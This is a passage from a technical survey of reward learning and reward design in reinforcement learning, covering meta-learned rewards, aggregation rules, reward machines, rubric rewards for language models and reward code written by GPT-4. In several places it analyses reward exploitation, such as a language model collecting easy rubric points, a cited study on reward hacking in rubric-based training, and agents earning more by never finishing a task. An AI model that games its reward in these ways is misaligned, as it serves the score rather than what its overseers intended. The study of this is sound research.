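| Reward learned from scratch | 42.4 | 87.9 | 48.1 | 89.9 |
| Reward pre-trained on all tasks, then adapted | 37.3 | 83.7 | 38.3 | 89.7 |
| MandRIL before seeing the demonstrations | 6.0 | 35.3 | 4.3 | 34.6 |
| MandRIL | 52.3 | 90.7 | 56.3 | 91.0 |

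Xu and colleagues report overall rates of 77.3% and 82.6% for MandRIL, about three to six points higher than these separate rates imply. MandRIL helped mainly with fetching. Ordinary pre-training on the same earlier tasks did worse than no pre-training. The earlier data helped only when the outer loop optimised the starting point for adaptation.

Comparisons demand less of the instructor than demonstrations do. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) trained a preference-based reward model on ten simulated robot-arm tasks and then adapted it to six others. Policies trained with the adapted model solved almost all six tasks nearly every time, using a twentieth of the comparisons needed by PEBBLE, an earlier method that learns each task separately. PEBBLE needed 25,000 comparisons to learn to open a drawer, so even a twentieth would be 1,250.

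A program answered those comparisons using the tasks' true rewards. Hejna and Sadigh also asked real people, on four tasks that needed about a hundred answers or fewer. The method asks about the pairs of clips on which several copies of the reward model disagree most, and the two clips often looked identical to people, a problem that had not appeared with the program. Hejna and Sadigh let users skip such questions and mixed in more randomly chosen ones. The adapted model then learned to close a window from human answers, which PEBBLE could not do.

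### Using success at the task as the second measure

If the instructor provides no examples, the outer loop can use the sparse reward itself. *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards* (Agarwal, Liang and colleagues, 2019) does this for tasks in which an agent can succeed by accident. In the paper's maze task, an agent that cannot see its surroundings receives an instruction such as "Right Up Up Right" and earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the goal. Going up, right, right and up also reaches the goal and earns the reward, although it does not follow the instruction.

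Their method, Meta Reward Learning or MeRL, gives successful attempts different rewards. For instruction $x$ and action sequence $a$,

$$R_\psi(a \mid x) = \big(\psi \cdot f(a,x)\big)\,R(a \mid x),$$

where $R$ is the 0-or-1 environment reward and the features $f$ compare the instruction with the actions, for instance by checking whether "Left" occurs as often as a certain action. The outer loop adjusts the weights $\psi$ to raise the agent's success on mazes held back from its training. An agent that has learned accidental routes will tend to hit traps there, so a reward that favours the instructed route should score better.

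Agarwal and colleagues trained agents on a set of successful routes, some of them accidental, through 49-cell grids with 14 traps. All the agents solved nearly every training maze. On 300 new mazes, the agent trained with the plain reward succeeded 69.8% of the time, the MeRL agent 74.5%, and an agent trained only on the instructed routes 92.6%. MeRL closed about a fifth of the gap between the plain reward and the instructed routes. On the mazes used in the outer loop, MeRL's gain over the plain reward was ten points instead of five, so the learned reward was partly specific to those mazes.

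They also tested MeRL on questions about Wikipedia tables, where the agent writes a short program and earns a reward of 1 if the program's answer is correct. When asked for the densest tree in India, an agent trained without MeRL wrote a program that found the densest tree in the whole table, which happened to grow in India. The MeRL agent's program selected the Indian trees first.

| Accuracy in per cent | WikiTableQuestions | WikiSQL |
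|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 42.9 | 72.4 |
| With a better search for successful programs | 43.3 | 74.2 |
| With the better search and MeRL | 44.1 | 74.8 |

The learned reward contributed only 0.8 of the 1.2-point total gain and 0.6 of the 2.4-point total gain, but it is fairly readable. It has eleven features, such as the share of a question's names and numbers that appear in the program, and after training it gives higher scores to short programs that use more of them.

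MeRL can detect an accidental success only if the behaviour that produced it fails in some held-back house. Crossing the rug delivers the mug in every house, so the outer loop would not penalise it, however many houses were held back.

Gupta and colleagues let a designer add hints, such as a bonus for moving towards the goal. Their method, BARFI, trains the agent on

$$r_\psi(s,a) = \psi_1(s,a) + \psi_2(s)\,r_{\text{env}}(s,a) + \psi_3(s)\,r_{\text{hint}}(s,a),$$

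and the outer loop sets all three parts to raise the environment return. It also chooses the discount factor for the inner loop and pays a penalty for a high one. An agent with a low discount factor barely looks ahead, so it can only learn well from a reward that distinguishes good actions immediately. ExpRD's short horizons serve the same purpose.

In one test, the agent had to balance a pole on a cart, with a maximum score of 500. The hints rewarded the agent for copying either a good policy or a bad one.

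| Use of the hints | Helpful hints | Misleading hints |
|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487 | 476 |
| Added to the environment reward | 499 | 9 |
| Used like a potential | 9 | 500 |

BARFI was the only method that handled both. The poor result for potential-based shaping in the last row does not contradict the theorem, which does not cover hints that depend on the action. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a hint of 1, an agent that follows the hint on two consecutive steps receives a shaping reward of $0.9 - 1 = -0.1$. The agent is therefore penalized for following advice, whether the advice is good or bad.

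BARFI treats a hint as misleading if following it lowers the environment return, and "Keep off the rug" is such a hint. If the instructor entered it as a penalty, the outer loop might learn to cancel it. Like potential-based shaping, BARFI keeps the environment reward as the objective even when the instructor wants something else.

### Potentials shared between tasks

The optimal value function is an ideal potential, as the corridor example showed, but finding it means solving the task. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, learned an approximation that many tasks can share. For each training task, the inner loop improves a network's value estimates with a step of ordinary reinforcement learning. The outer loop then moves the shared network towards the improved estimates. In their mazes, the network's input marks the goal and obstacles, so one network can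 produce a different potential for each maze.

An agent trained on carts with poles of different lengths learned to balance new poles for the full 200 steps in four updates, while MAML needed eight from the same starting point. A potential depends only on the state, so it can also help agents with a different set of actions. In training, agents could only push the cart left or right with a fixed force, but the learned potential also sped up learning for agents that could choose how hard to push.

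*HMRL* (Hua, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shares a potential between environments that look different to the agent. In one version of a hallway task, the agent sees through its own camera, and in the other it sees the whole scene from outside. The potential depends only on the coordinates of the agent and the target. Agents learned faster with it than with several earlier meta-learning methods, both in the hallway and in three mazes.

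Hua and colleagues state that the potential does not change the best policy on new tasks. But their proof omits the potential of the final state, which will not be zero for a network that gives its highest scores near the target unless someone sets it to zero.

Both teams displayed their potentials as heat maps, and most of the maps look right, with values rising towards the goal. The heat map was useful in one of Hua and colleagues' tests, although a map that looks right does not prove that one understands the reward. On a new hallway map, the highest potential was some way from the target, and a person could have spotted this before training began. The misleading peak disappeared after further training on the new hallway map.

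But readers could not tell from the heat map what the agents would do. With the uncorrected potential, the agent with its own camera drifted towards the misleading point, while the agent with the outside view did not.

Even the rewards are hard to read from the map's brightness, because the agent earns the discounted change in potential. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a step from 0.80 up to 0.85 earns $0.9 \times 0.85 - 0.80 = -0.035$, although Hua and colleagues say that moving to a higher potential earns a positive reward. If the potentials are negative, a step down from −0.80 to −0.85 earns $+0.035$. The map also leaves out the environment reward.

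BARFI's maps have a similar limitation. In a small grid, a designer's hint gave a reward of 50 for entering the central cell, which encourages an agent to keep re-entering it instead of collecting 100 at the goal. A map of the learned weight $\psi_3$ shows that BARFI turned this bonus into a penalty. The map explains the correction well, but the agent's actual reward in that cell also depends on $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$.

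### Reusable rewards for stages

Mu, Liu and Su (2024), in *DrS*, learn a reward on some tasks and reuse it on others without an outer loop. They divide a task into stages, such as grasping an object, moving it to its destination and holding still, and write a short test for each stage. For every stage $k$, a discriminator learns to tell attempts that got further than this stage from attempts that didn't. The reward for reaching state $s'$ in stage $k$ is

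$$R(s') = k + \tfrac{1}{3}\tanh\big(D_k(s')\big).$$

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the reward is between 0.67 and 1.33 in stage 1 and between 1.67 and 2.33 in stage 2, so reaching a later stage always raises it. DrS avoids the problem AGILE's discriminator had with successful agents by using the environment's success signal for each attempt, so its discriminators remain useful after training.

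The rewards also worked for new objects. Mu and colleagues learned a pick-and-place reward from 74 objects and used it to train a new agent on 1,600 others. They also learned a reward from 10 taps and used it on 50 others, and learned one from 4 cabinet doors and used it on 6 others. Agents trained with the learned rewards did about as well as those trained with expert-written rewards on pick-and-place and taps, but worse on doors. However, the expert reward for doors took over 100 lines of code, while DrS needed only two tests, whether the robot has grasped the handle and whether the door is open far enough. The stages were essential, since a pick-and-place reward with a single stage failed on the new objects.

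The whole-number part of this reward is easy to interpret because it is the stage number, but the fraction comes from a neural network and has no such meaning. Like a goal map's raw scores, this reward can also favour never finishing the task. For example, if success gave a reward of 3 once and ended the episode, an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ could get a discounted return of about 20 by staying in stage 2 forever.

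### Whether the environment reward is still necessary

Some of these methods can adapt a reward to a new goal from five pictures, which makes the environment reward unnecessary, at least once the earlier training is over.

| Method | What guides the learning of the reward | Input for a new task | Environment reward on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot goal inference | Labelled pictures | Five pictures of success | Not needed |
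| MandRIL | Demonstrations | A few demonstrations | Not needed |
| Few-shot preferences | Comparisons | More comparisons | Not needed |
| MeRL | Success on held-back tasks | An instruction | Needed for any further training |
| BARFI | Environment return | Hints | Needed |
| Shared potentials | Values or returns from earlier tasks | None | Needed |
| DrS | Success and stage tests | Stage tests | Needed, as the test for success |

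MeRL multiplies its learned reward by the environment reward, so a failed attempt still earns nothing. The learned reward can rank successes but cannot help an agent find the first one. In a blog post about MeRL, Agarwal and Norouzi (2019) propose learning a dense reward as future work. Potentials give feedback before the first success, but they cannot replace the environment reward either.

Even the methods in the first three rows may depend on an environment reward at an earlier stage. Hejna and Sadigh used the true rewards of ten tasks to generate their training comparisons. They suggest other ways to get comparisons, such as ranking the behaviour of a policy trained for a task above that of policies trained for other tasks, but this requires policies that have already been trained.

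### When the new task is unlike the earlier ones

Meta-learning reduces the number of examples a new task needs by learning in advance what tends to matter and what doesn't. Xie and colleagues varied the position of the robot arm and the colour and position of the beads in their training pictures so that the classifier would ignore these differences. If a new goal depended on the beads' colour, the classifier would have to unlearn from five pictures what it had learned from 360 training tasks. The real robot had a milder version of this problem. Its most common failure occurred when unfamiliar objects were nearby.

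Small departures from the training tasks can be harmless. Xu and colleagues tested MandRIL in a simulated game world with objects whose pictures had not appeared in training, and it still learned from fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. With about 20 demonstrations, a reward learned from scratch did equally well.

Hejna and Sadigh expect starting from scratch to work better for a task that differs greatly from the earlier ones. They did not test this directly, but one of their tasks, closing a door, gives it some support. A robot can close the door by slamming its arm into it, and PEBBLE, which starts from scratch, made good progress on this task with human answers. The pre-trained reward made the task harder by encouraging the robot to grasp the handle first, as earlier tasks had required. The instructor may, however, prefer a robot that uses the handle.

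A poor match can slow learning if the robot uses the reward as a potential, but it changes the task if the reward replaces the environment reward. The instructor can check for errors by holding out a few examples, including failures, and seeing how the adapted reward scores them. For the mug robot, good examples to hold out would be a delivery across the rug and one across the kitchen mat.

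## Combining several rewards into one

An agent that crosses the rug to make a delivery meets one of the instructor's demands and breaks another. Each demand has its own score, but the agent has to train on a single number. The aggregation rule is the formula that combines the separate scores into that number. Changing the rule can change which behaviour is best, even if every separate score stays the same.

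### Five rules and three deliveries

Suppose the mug is full and the instructor says, "Bring me the coffee quickly, don't spill it, and keep off the rug." The robot can drive straight across the rug, cut the corner with one wheel on the rug's edge, or take the detour around it. The scores below are invented and run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| Route | No spill | Off the rug | Quick |
|---|---|---|---|
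| Straight | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Corner | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Detour | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Let $s_i$ be the score on demand $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. The main rules are:

- Weighted sum: $\sum_i w_i s_i$.
- Minimum: $\min_i s_i$, the worst score.
- Product: $\prod_i s_i$.
- Sum of logs: $\sum_i \log s_i$.
- Strict priority: compare two behaviours on the most important demand, and look at the next demand only if they tie.

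| Rule | Straight | Corner | Detour | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (weights of 1/3) | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.67 | straight, detour, corner |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | corner, detour, straight |
| Product | 0.10 | 0.144 | 0.16 | detour, corner, straight |
| Sum of logs | −2.30 | −1.94 | −1.83 | detour, corner, straight |
| Strict priority, rug first | 3rd | 2nd | 1st | detour, corner, straight |

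Under the weighted sum, the route across the rug wins because it is fast and keeps the mug full. If avoiding the rug has 1.2 times the weight of each other demand, the detour wins instead. The corner route wins only if avoiding spills has at most an eleventh of the weight of speed, so an instructor who wants that compromise is unlikely to find it by adjusting weights.

Taking the minimum selects the compromise at once, but it rewards the robot only for improving its worst score. Strict priority has the opposite weakness, because a difference of 0.01 in the rug score outranks any difference in speed.

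The sum of logs acts like "and" because changes in low scores affect it most. Raising a score from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.69, while raising one from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.12. If each score is the probability of meeting a demand, and the demands are independent, the sum is the log of the probability of meeting them all. A score of 0 would make the sum minus infinity, so in practice scores need a minimum above 0.

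Since the log of a product is the sum of the logs, the two rules always rank single deliveries in the same order, but they can rank averages over many deliveries differently. Suppose the robot on the detour skids onto the rug one time in five, and gets a rug score of 0.01 when it does. Its average product falls to 0.128, which is still better than the straight route's, but its average sum of logs falls to −2.75, which is worse.

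### What a weight does and doesn't reveal

The influence of a reward term depends on its unit and how often it applies, as well as its weight, so the weights can't be read as a list of priorities. If the designer measures distance in centimetres instead of metres, the same weight has a hundred times the effect. Frequency matters because the agent adds up rewards over time. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 once for a delivery and a penalty of 0.1 for each step on the rug. Crossing the rug in four steps gives a total penalty of 0.4. If an engineer doubles the rate at which the robot chooses actions but leaves the weights unchanged, the same crossing takes eight steps and the penalty rises to 0.8.

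A standard running task for a simulated two-legged robot shows how far behaviour can depart from the weights. Its hand-written reward is

$$\frac{3\cdot\text{stand} + \text{upright}}{4}\times\frac{5\cdot\text{move}+1}{6},$$

where the three components score the height of the torso, its angle and the robot's speed. Height has three times the weight of angle. Yet Yu, Wu and Ke (2026), in *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, found that the trained robot kept its torso upright and failed to stand tall enough. The product offers a possible explanation. Letting "stand" slip from 1 to 0.8 costs 15% of the reward, and the robot wins that back if crouching raises "move" from 0.5 to about 0.62.

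Some methods learn the weights, as BARFI did when it blended a designer's hints with the environment reward. Yu and colleagues do away with the formula that the designer has to write. In their test-driven reinforcement learning, the designer writes pass-fail tests, such as "the torso stays above 1.2", and indicative tests, which return a number such as average speed. Both kinds judge a whole trajectory. To compare two trajectories, the algorithm goes through these steps until one of them wins:

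1. If both pass every test, call it a tie and stop.
2. Prefer the one that passes more tests.
3. Go through the pass-fail tests, starting with the one that past attempts failed most often, and prefer the first trajectory to pass where the other fails.
4. Compare the indicative results, starting with the measure that training has improved least.

A neural network then uses the Bradley-Terry formula to learn a return that fits these comparisons, and a second network divides that return into rewards for individual steps.

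With a pass mark of 0.5 on each demand, each of the three coffee deliveries passes two of the three tests. Their ranking then depends on which test the robot has failed most often so far, so it can change during training. This is reasonable if the aim is to pass every test eventually, but it gives no stable ranking when the demands cannot all be met.

On simulated control tasks, the method matched or beat the hand-written rewards, and the running robot met the height and angle requirements at the same speed as before. The robot learned more slowly at first, and its posture and speed fluctuated more. Yu and colleagues built the tests from the components of the hand-written rewards, so the experiments show that a designer can do without the weights, but they still have to know what to measure. Yu and colleagues also prove that training moves the policy towards passing all the tests if the learned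 return is never lower for trajectories closer to that goal. Nobody can measure that closeness in advance, so the four steps are a rule of thumb for estimating it.

### Order and memory

None of these rules can express "Wipe your wheels on the mat, then bring me the mug." When the robot hands over the mug, its position and gripper look the same whether or not it wiped its wheels, so the reward has to depend on something that happened earlier.

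A reward machine supplies the memory. It is a finite automaton, a set of stages with rules for moving between them, and it has:

- a finite set of stages $U$, with a starting stage $u_0$ and some final stages;
- a list of yes-or-no facts about the world, such as "on the mat";
- a function $\delta_u(u,\omega)$ that gives the next stage, where $\omega$ is the set of facts that are true at this step;
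- a function $\delta_r(u,\omega)$ that gives the reward.

For the wheels, three rules are enough. Anything else leaves the stage as it is and pays nothing.

| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels dirty | On the mat | Wheels wiped | 0 |
| Wheels dirty | Mug handed over | Finished | 0 |
| Wheels wiped | Mug handed over | Finished | 1 |

An agent that sees both the state $s$ and the stage $u$ needs no other memory, so ordinary learning algorithms work. A person can also follow the table, but it doesn't specify how the robot recognises a mat, and its reward is sparse.

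Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, deal with both problems. From recordings labelled with the true facts at each moment, their method learns to recognise each fact. It also learns a value $V_x(s)$ for how close the agent is to making fact $x$ true, and another for making it false. It then builds a potential for any machine that uses these facts:

$$\Phi(s,u) \approx \max_{\text{exits from } u} V_{\varphi}(s)\,\big(r + \gamma\, v(u')\big).$$

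Each exit from stage $u$ has a condition $\varphi$, a reward $r$ and a next stage $u'$. The next stage's rough value, $v(u')$, is computed from the machine alone. When a condition has several parts, the method takes the minimum of their values for "and" and the maximum for "or". With $n$ facts, it needs only $2n$ learned values, regardless of how many machines people write.

The minimum overestimates the value of the combined goal. If a red circle and a blue triangle are both nearby, "red" and "triangle" both have high values, even if the only red triangle is far away. Because the estimate is only used as a potential, this error should at most slow learning.

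Li and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm with three boxes and two drawers, using 350 recordings, none of which involved more than one box. The arm nevertheless learned to pick up the red, blue and green boxes in that order, and succeeded in every test. On a harder task, finding a green box that may be in a closed drawer and lifting it, it succeeded 61% of the time. Without the shaping, or with a potential that depended only on the stage, the method scored zero on all the arm tasks. A reward model trained on the same recordings to predict the reward for each whole task directly also scored zero on all of them.

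In a simpler grid world, OpenAI's o3 model translated verbal descriptions of the tasks into reward machines without special training. An instructor could check each translation line by line. Errors in recognising the facts are harder to spot, and Li and colleagues say ambiguous facts remain a risk.

### Objectives with different time preferences

Memory can be necessary even if the instruction never mentions order. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play pays 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, because its pleasure is mostly immediate. Work pays 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives these values:

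| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. Tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again. It keeps playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that no choice of weights avoids this kind of problem in general. The theorem asks that the combined preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, that today's plan for tomorrow agree with tomorrow's preferences, and that the combination be indifferent between two options whenever every objective is. It also asks that every objective have some influence and that the rule work for any set of objectives. The combined value must then be a weighted sum, $V = w_1V_1 + w_2V_2$, with the same weights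 in every state. It must also have a single discount factor $\gamma$ of its own. Comparing the two requirements one step later gives

$$w_1\gamma_1 = w_1\gamma \quad\text{and}\quad w_2\gamma_2 = w_2\gamma,$$

which is possible only if $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2$.

The agent can avoid this problem by letting the weights depend on the past. At each step, it multiplies each objective's weight by $\gamma_i/\gamma$, which requires storing one extra number per objective. With $\gamma = 1$, the weights after a day of play are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. A second day of play followed by work is then worth 2.68, while starting work at once is worth 2.70, so the agent starts work as planned.

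This solution makes decisions on every later day follow the first day's preferences. Pitis considers this undesirable when preferences change, and suggests gradually reducing the old weights. Most methods in this field avoid the problem by using one discount factor for all rewards. But an instructor who wants coffee now and a clean rug for years has two time preferences, and a single discount factor misrepresents at least one of them.

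### Rubrics

A good answer to a medical question also has to meet several demands. A rubric lists them as written criteria, and a second language model, the judge, checks an answer against the list. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a language model and compared two ways of combining the criteria. In explicit aggregation, the judge decides separately whether the answer meets each criterion ($c_j = 1$) or not ($c_j = 0$), and the reward is

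$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole list of criteria and gives one grade from 1 to 10.

One of their rubrics concerns how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. It has two essential criteria, three important, one optional and one pitfall, whose weights total 5.3. An answer that meets every criterion except the essential one about the safe dose scores $4.3/5.3 \approx 0.81$.

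Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. Compared with a judge that graded answers without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. In a separate comparison on HealthBench, a judge without a rubric led to a score of 23.9%, a judge with a reference answer to 31.7%, and a rubric written using that answer to 35.9%. The importance labels seemed to add little, since training gave 37.2% with them and 38.8% without. Gunjal and colleagues still regard the weighted sum as easier to interpret, though brittle. With implicit aggregation, a reader can see the criteria but not how the judge weighed them.

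Later work has strengthened the case against the plain sum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model on medical rubrics and measured its coverage (the score on detailed criteria like those used in training) and its appropriateness (the score on doctors' criteria that the training left out).

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
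| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall grade | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Weighted sum with other weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |

The criteria in the second, third and fourth rows are identical word for word, so the difference between them comes from the aggregation. Shorter answers recovered almost nothing. The explanation lies in what each criterion pays. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model meets criterion $i$. Under a sum, raising any $p_i$ pays in proportion to its weight, however easy the criterion is. If a group counts only when all its criteria hold, raising $p_i$ pays in proportion to the product of the other probabilities. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, work on the weak criterion pays $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ per unit, and work on either strong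 one pays 0.18. The sum would pay the same for all three, and a model that finds easy points will collect them. (How models exploit rubrics is a subject of its own.)

Groups that gave partial credit did about as well as strict groups. None of these rewards restored appropriateness to its level before training, partly because the group scores are still added together. The plain sum improved appropriateness in writing tasks, so whether it does damage depends on the subject. A language model did all the scoring, so the exact figures are less certain than the ranking of the rewards.

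Other repairs keep the sum but limit which failures high scores elsewhere can offset. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. This gives essential criteria a form of strict priority, and the sum ranks the answers that pass. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, point out that very different answers can earn the same total. They treat the pattern of met and unmet criteria as evidence about one underlying quality, much as some exams weight questions by how well they separate strong candidates from weak ones. On hard medical and science criteria, this method scored 2.8 to 5.6 points higher than the standard training method.

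Constraints also need care. The formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an answer points for every undesirable property it lacks, so an empty answer starts with a positive score.

### Equal weights with unequal influence

The problem of scale returns when the judge gives degrees of confidence instead of a plain yes or no. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, write the judge's score on criterion $k$ as

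$$D_k = a_k + \Delta_k Y_k + \varepsilon_k,$$

where $Y_k$ is 1 if the answer really meets the criterion and 0 if not, $a_k$ is the average score of answers that don't meet it, and $\varepsilon_k$ is noise. The gain $\Delta_k$ is the gap between the average scores of answers that do and don't meet it. In a weighted sum, meeting the criterion is worth $w_k\Delta_k$, not $w_k$. If the judge's gap is 20 for "names the dose" and 5 for "advises caution", equal weights give the dose four times the influence. Anyone who reads only the weights will miss this.

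Fan and colleagues tried to correct the imbalance between criteria by rescaling them all to the same gain, using true labels that a real system would not have. The share of answer groups that one judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise. The imbalance also helps when the better answer meets the criteria with large gains. The judge ranked 99% of such pairs correctly, compared with 86% of the pairs in which the imbalance favoured the worse answer. Fan and colleagues had more success limiting how much any one criterion can contribute to the difference between two answers.

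*From Structure to Validity* (2026) found that neither new weights nor a hierarchy of criteria consistently improved rubric-based evaluation. This result is compatible with the collapse in the medical experiment. Most sensible rules will rank the fixed answers in an evaluation similarly, but during training the model changes its answers to suit the rule.

### Components that interfere

Reward components may not work together even when they are on the same scale. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) normalised and then added five rewards for programs written by language models: correct format, valid syntax, passing an automatic check without being run, similarity to a reference solution, and passing tests when run.

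The table shows the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Qwen2.5-Coder generates text from left to right, while DiffuCoder is a diffusion model, which fills in masked text over several passes.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Coder | DiffuCoder |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 88.4 | 65.2 |
| Format alone | 88.4 | 62.2 |
| Running the tests alone | 91.5 | 59.1 |
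| Format + tests | 86.6 | 47.6 |
| All five | 90.9 | 58.5 |
| Four in stages | 90.2 | 64.6 |

Rewarding format and tests together harmed DiffuCoder far more than rewarding either alone. Its scores fell on only some benchmarks, and on another set of short tasks they stayed level or rose slightly. Training in stages recovered most of the loss. The model trains first on format, then on syntax, the automatic check and finally the tests, moving to the next stage when its recent average reward passes 0.8. The schedule resembles a reward machine whose stages span all of training instead of one episode. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that diffusion models are more sensitive because they can't respond to a reward by writing longer answers, but they did not test this.

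### Joining several kinds of feedback

People can also supply the reward components. In *Freeform Preference Learning* (2026), they name the dimensions on which they compare two behaviours, so an instructor could prefer one delivery for being faster and the other for being gentler on the rug. An agent still needs a rule for combining these dimensions before it can train on them.

A different problem arises when all the feedback concerns one reward but comes in different forms. An instructor may demonstrate a delivery, compare two others, rate a fourth and press the stop button during a fifth. Earlier methods usually gave each form its own error term and chose weights for them by hand. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, use Bayes' rule instead:

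$$P(R \mid \text{all feedback}) \propto P(R)\prod_m P(\text{feedback of type } m \mid R).$$

Each type of feedback needs a model of how people produce it. Comparisons can follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and a stop can become more likely as the agent's mistakes accumulate. Suppose reward A penalises the rug, reward B favours the wall, and both seem equally likely. The instructor stops a robot on the rug, which has an invented probability of 0.5 under A and 0.1 under B. The instructor also prefers the clean delivery in a comparison, which has a probability of 0.73 under A and 0.5 under B. The probability of A becomes $0.365/(0.365+0.05) \approx 0.88$. Someone has to specify how reliably people stop and compare, but not how much a stop should count relative to a comparison.

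MAVRL with all four types of feedback scored between 93.5 and 100 in six simulated environments, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward. Training separate rewards and averaging them scored between 47 and 94 in the four environments where Baur and colleagues tried it. Fewer types of feedback were sometimes better. In a lunar landing game, demonstrations alone scored 115.7, compared with 93.5 for all four types. In small grids with a fixed total amount of feedback, one informative type often beat a mixture.

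A program generated all the feedback, so the models of human behaviour were correct unless Baur and colleagues deliberately made them wrong. In two of the grids, the combined method kept at least 90% of its score when they corrupted the comparisons, ratings or stops, but between 38% and 50% when they corrupted the demonstrations.

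## Rewards written as programs

Since 2023, language models have taken over much of the work of writing the formulas, tests and stages that combine several demands into one reward. They write the whole reward as source code. A reward program is a function that takes the current state of the environment, and sometimes the action, and returns the reward for that step. It can contain any of the devices described so far, such as potentials, penalties, products and stages. Many researchers who develop these methods call code interpretable by nature, because its terms have names and a person can work out their values by hand.

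### From an instruction to code

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Reward*, gave the language model GPT-4 up to four things:

1. The instruction, such as "push the chair to the marked position".
2. A description of the environment, written as Python classes that list the objects, their variables and the type of each variable.
3. A list of useful functions, for instance for computing distances and rotations.
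4. In some runs, one worked example, consisting of the most similar earlier instruction and a reward program that experts had checked.

GPT-4 writes a reward function, and the system runs it. If the code crashes, GPT-4 receives the error message and tries again, which reduced the share of faulty programs from 10% to almost zero. A reinforcement learning algorithm then uses the function to train an agent. A person watches a video of the agent and types a comment, which GPT-4 uses to revise the function.

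Tayal and colleagues point out that reward code must compile, run and reflect the original intent. A computer can check the first two, but the third requires someone or something to judge the program or the behaviour it produces.

### A program for the mug

Suppose the environment description gives the robot's position, the distances between objects in metres, the area of the rug, and who is holding the mug. For "Bring me the mug, and keep off the rug," a language model might write this:

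```python
def reward(robot, mug, person, rug):
    if person.holds(mug):
        return 10.0
    if robot.holds(mug):
        r = 0.5 + 0.5 * exp(-distance(robot, person))
    else:
        r = 0.5 * exp(-distance(robot, mug))
    if rug.contains(robot.position):
        r = r - 1.0
    return r
```

Line 1 lists the program's inputs. Lines 2 and 3 give a reward of 10 for the delivery, which ends the episode. While the robot is carrying the mug, lines 4 and 5 give a reward between 0.5 and 1 that rises as the robot gets closer to the person, from 0.57 at two metres to 0.80 at half a metre. Lines 6 and 7 guide the robot to the mug in the same way, with a reward of at most 0.5, so picking up the mug is always an improvement. Lines 8 and 9 subtract 1 for each step on the rug, and line 10 returns the result.

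Line 8 tests a single point, probably the robot's centre, so the robot can run one wheel along the edge of the rug without a penalty. A careful reader could notice this. It is harder to notice that the robot may earn more by stopping half a metre from the person and keeping the mug, because this depends on the discount factor $\gamma$, which is a setting of the learning algorithm and is not in the program. With $\gamma = 0.9$, waiting there forever is worth $0.80/0.1 = 8$, which is less than the 10 for handing the mug over. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is worth 80, so the best policy never hands the mug over.

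### From one draft to many candidates

In Language to Rewards, an earlier system published by Wenhao Yu and colleagues in 2023, the language model assembled the reward from functions that engineers had designed. The reward had the same form at every time step. Instead of reinforcement learning, the system used a planner that simulated the robot's movements. When Xie and colleagues adapted its prompt for reinforcement learning, it worked on only two tasks in ManiSkill2, a set of simulated robot tasks. It could not handle objects whose shape cannot be described by a single point, such as an office chair.

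Free-form code covered more tasks. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, agents trained on GPT-4's programs roughly matched or outperformed agents trained on expert-written rewards in both success and learning speed. Simulated robots also learned six new movements, including a back flip, with success rates of at least 94%. The researchers judged success from videos.

Human comments helped in two further tests, though the researchers wrote the comments themselves. A four-legged robot told to lie down did so upside down, and one comment about its torso fixed this. In a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised success from zero to nearly 100% when GPT-4 started from a worked example. The improvement was smaller when GPT-4's first draft was poor.

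Eureka, which Ma and colleagues also published in 2023, replaced the human comments with an automated search. The language model writes several reward programs, and the system trains an agent on each and keeps the best program. The model then receives statistics on each component of that program's reward and writes the next set. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports that programs from such methods matched or surpassed expert-written rewards on standard movement and manipulation tasks.

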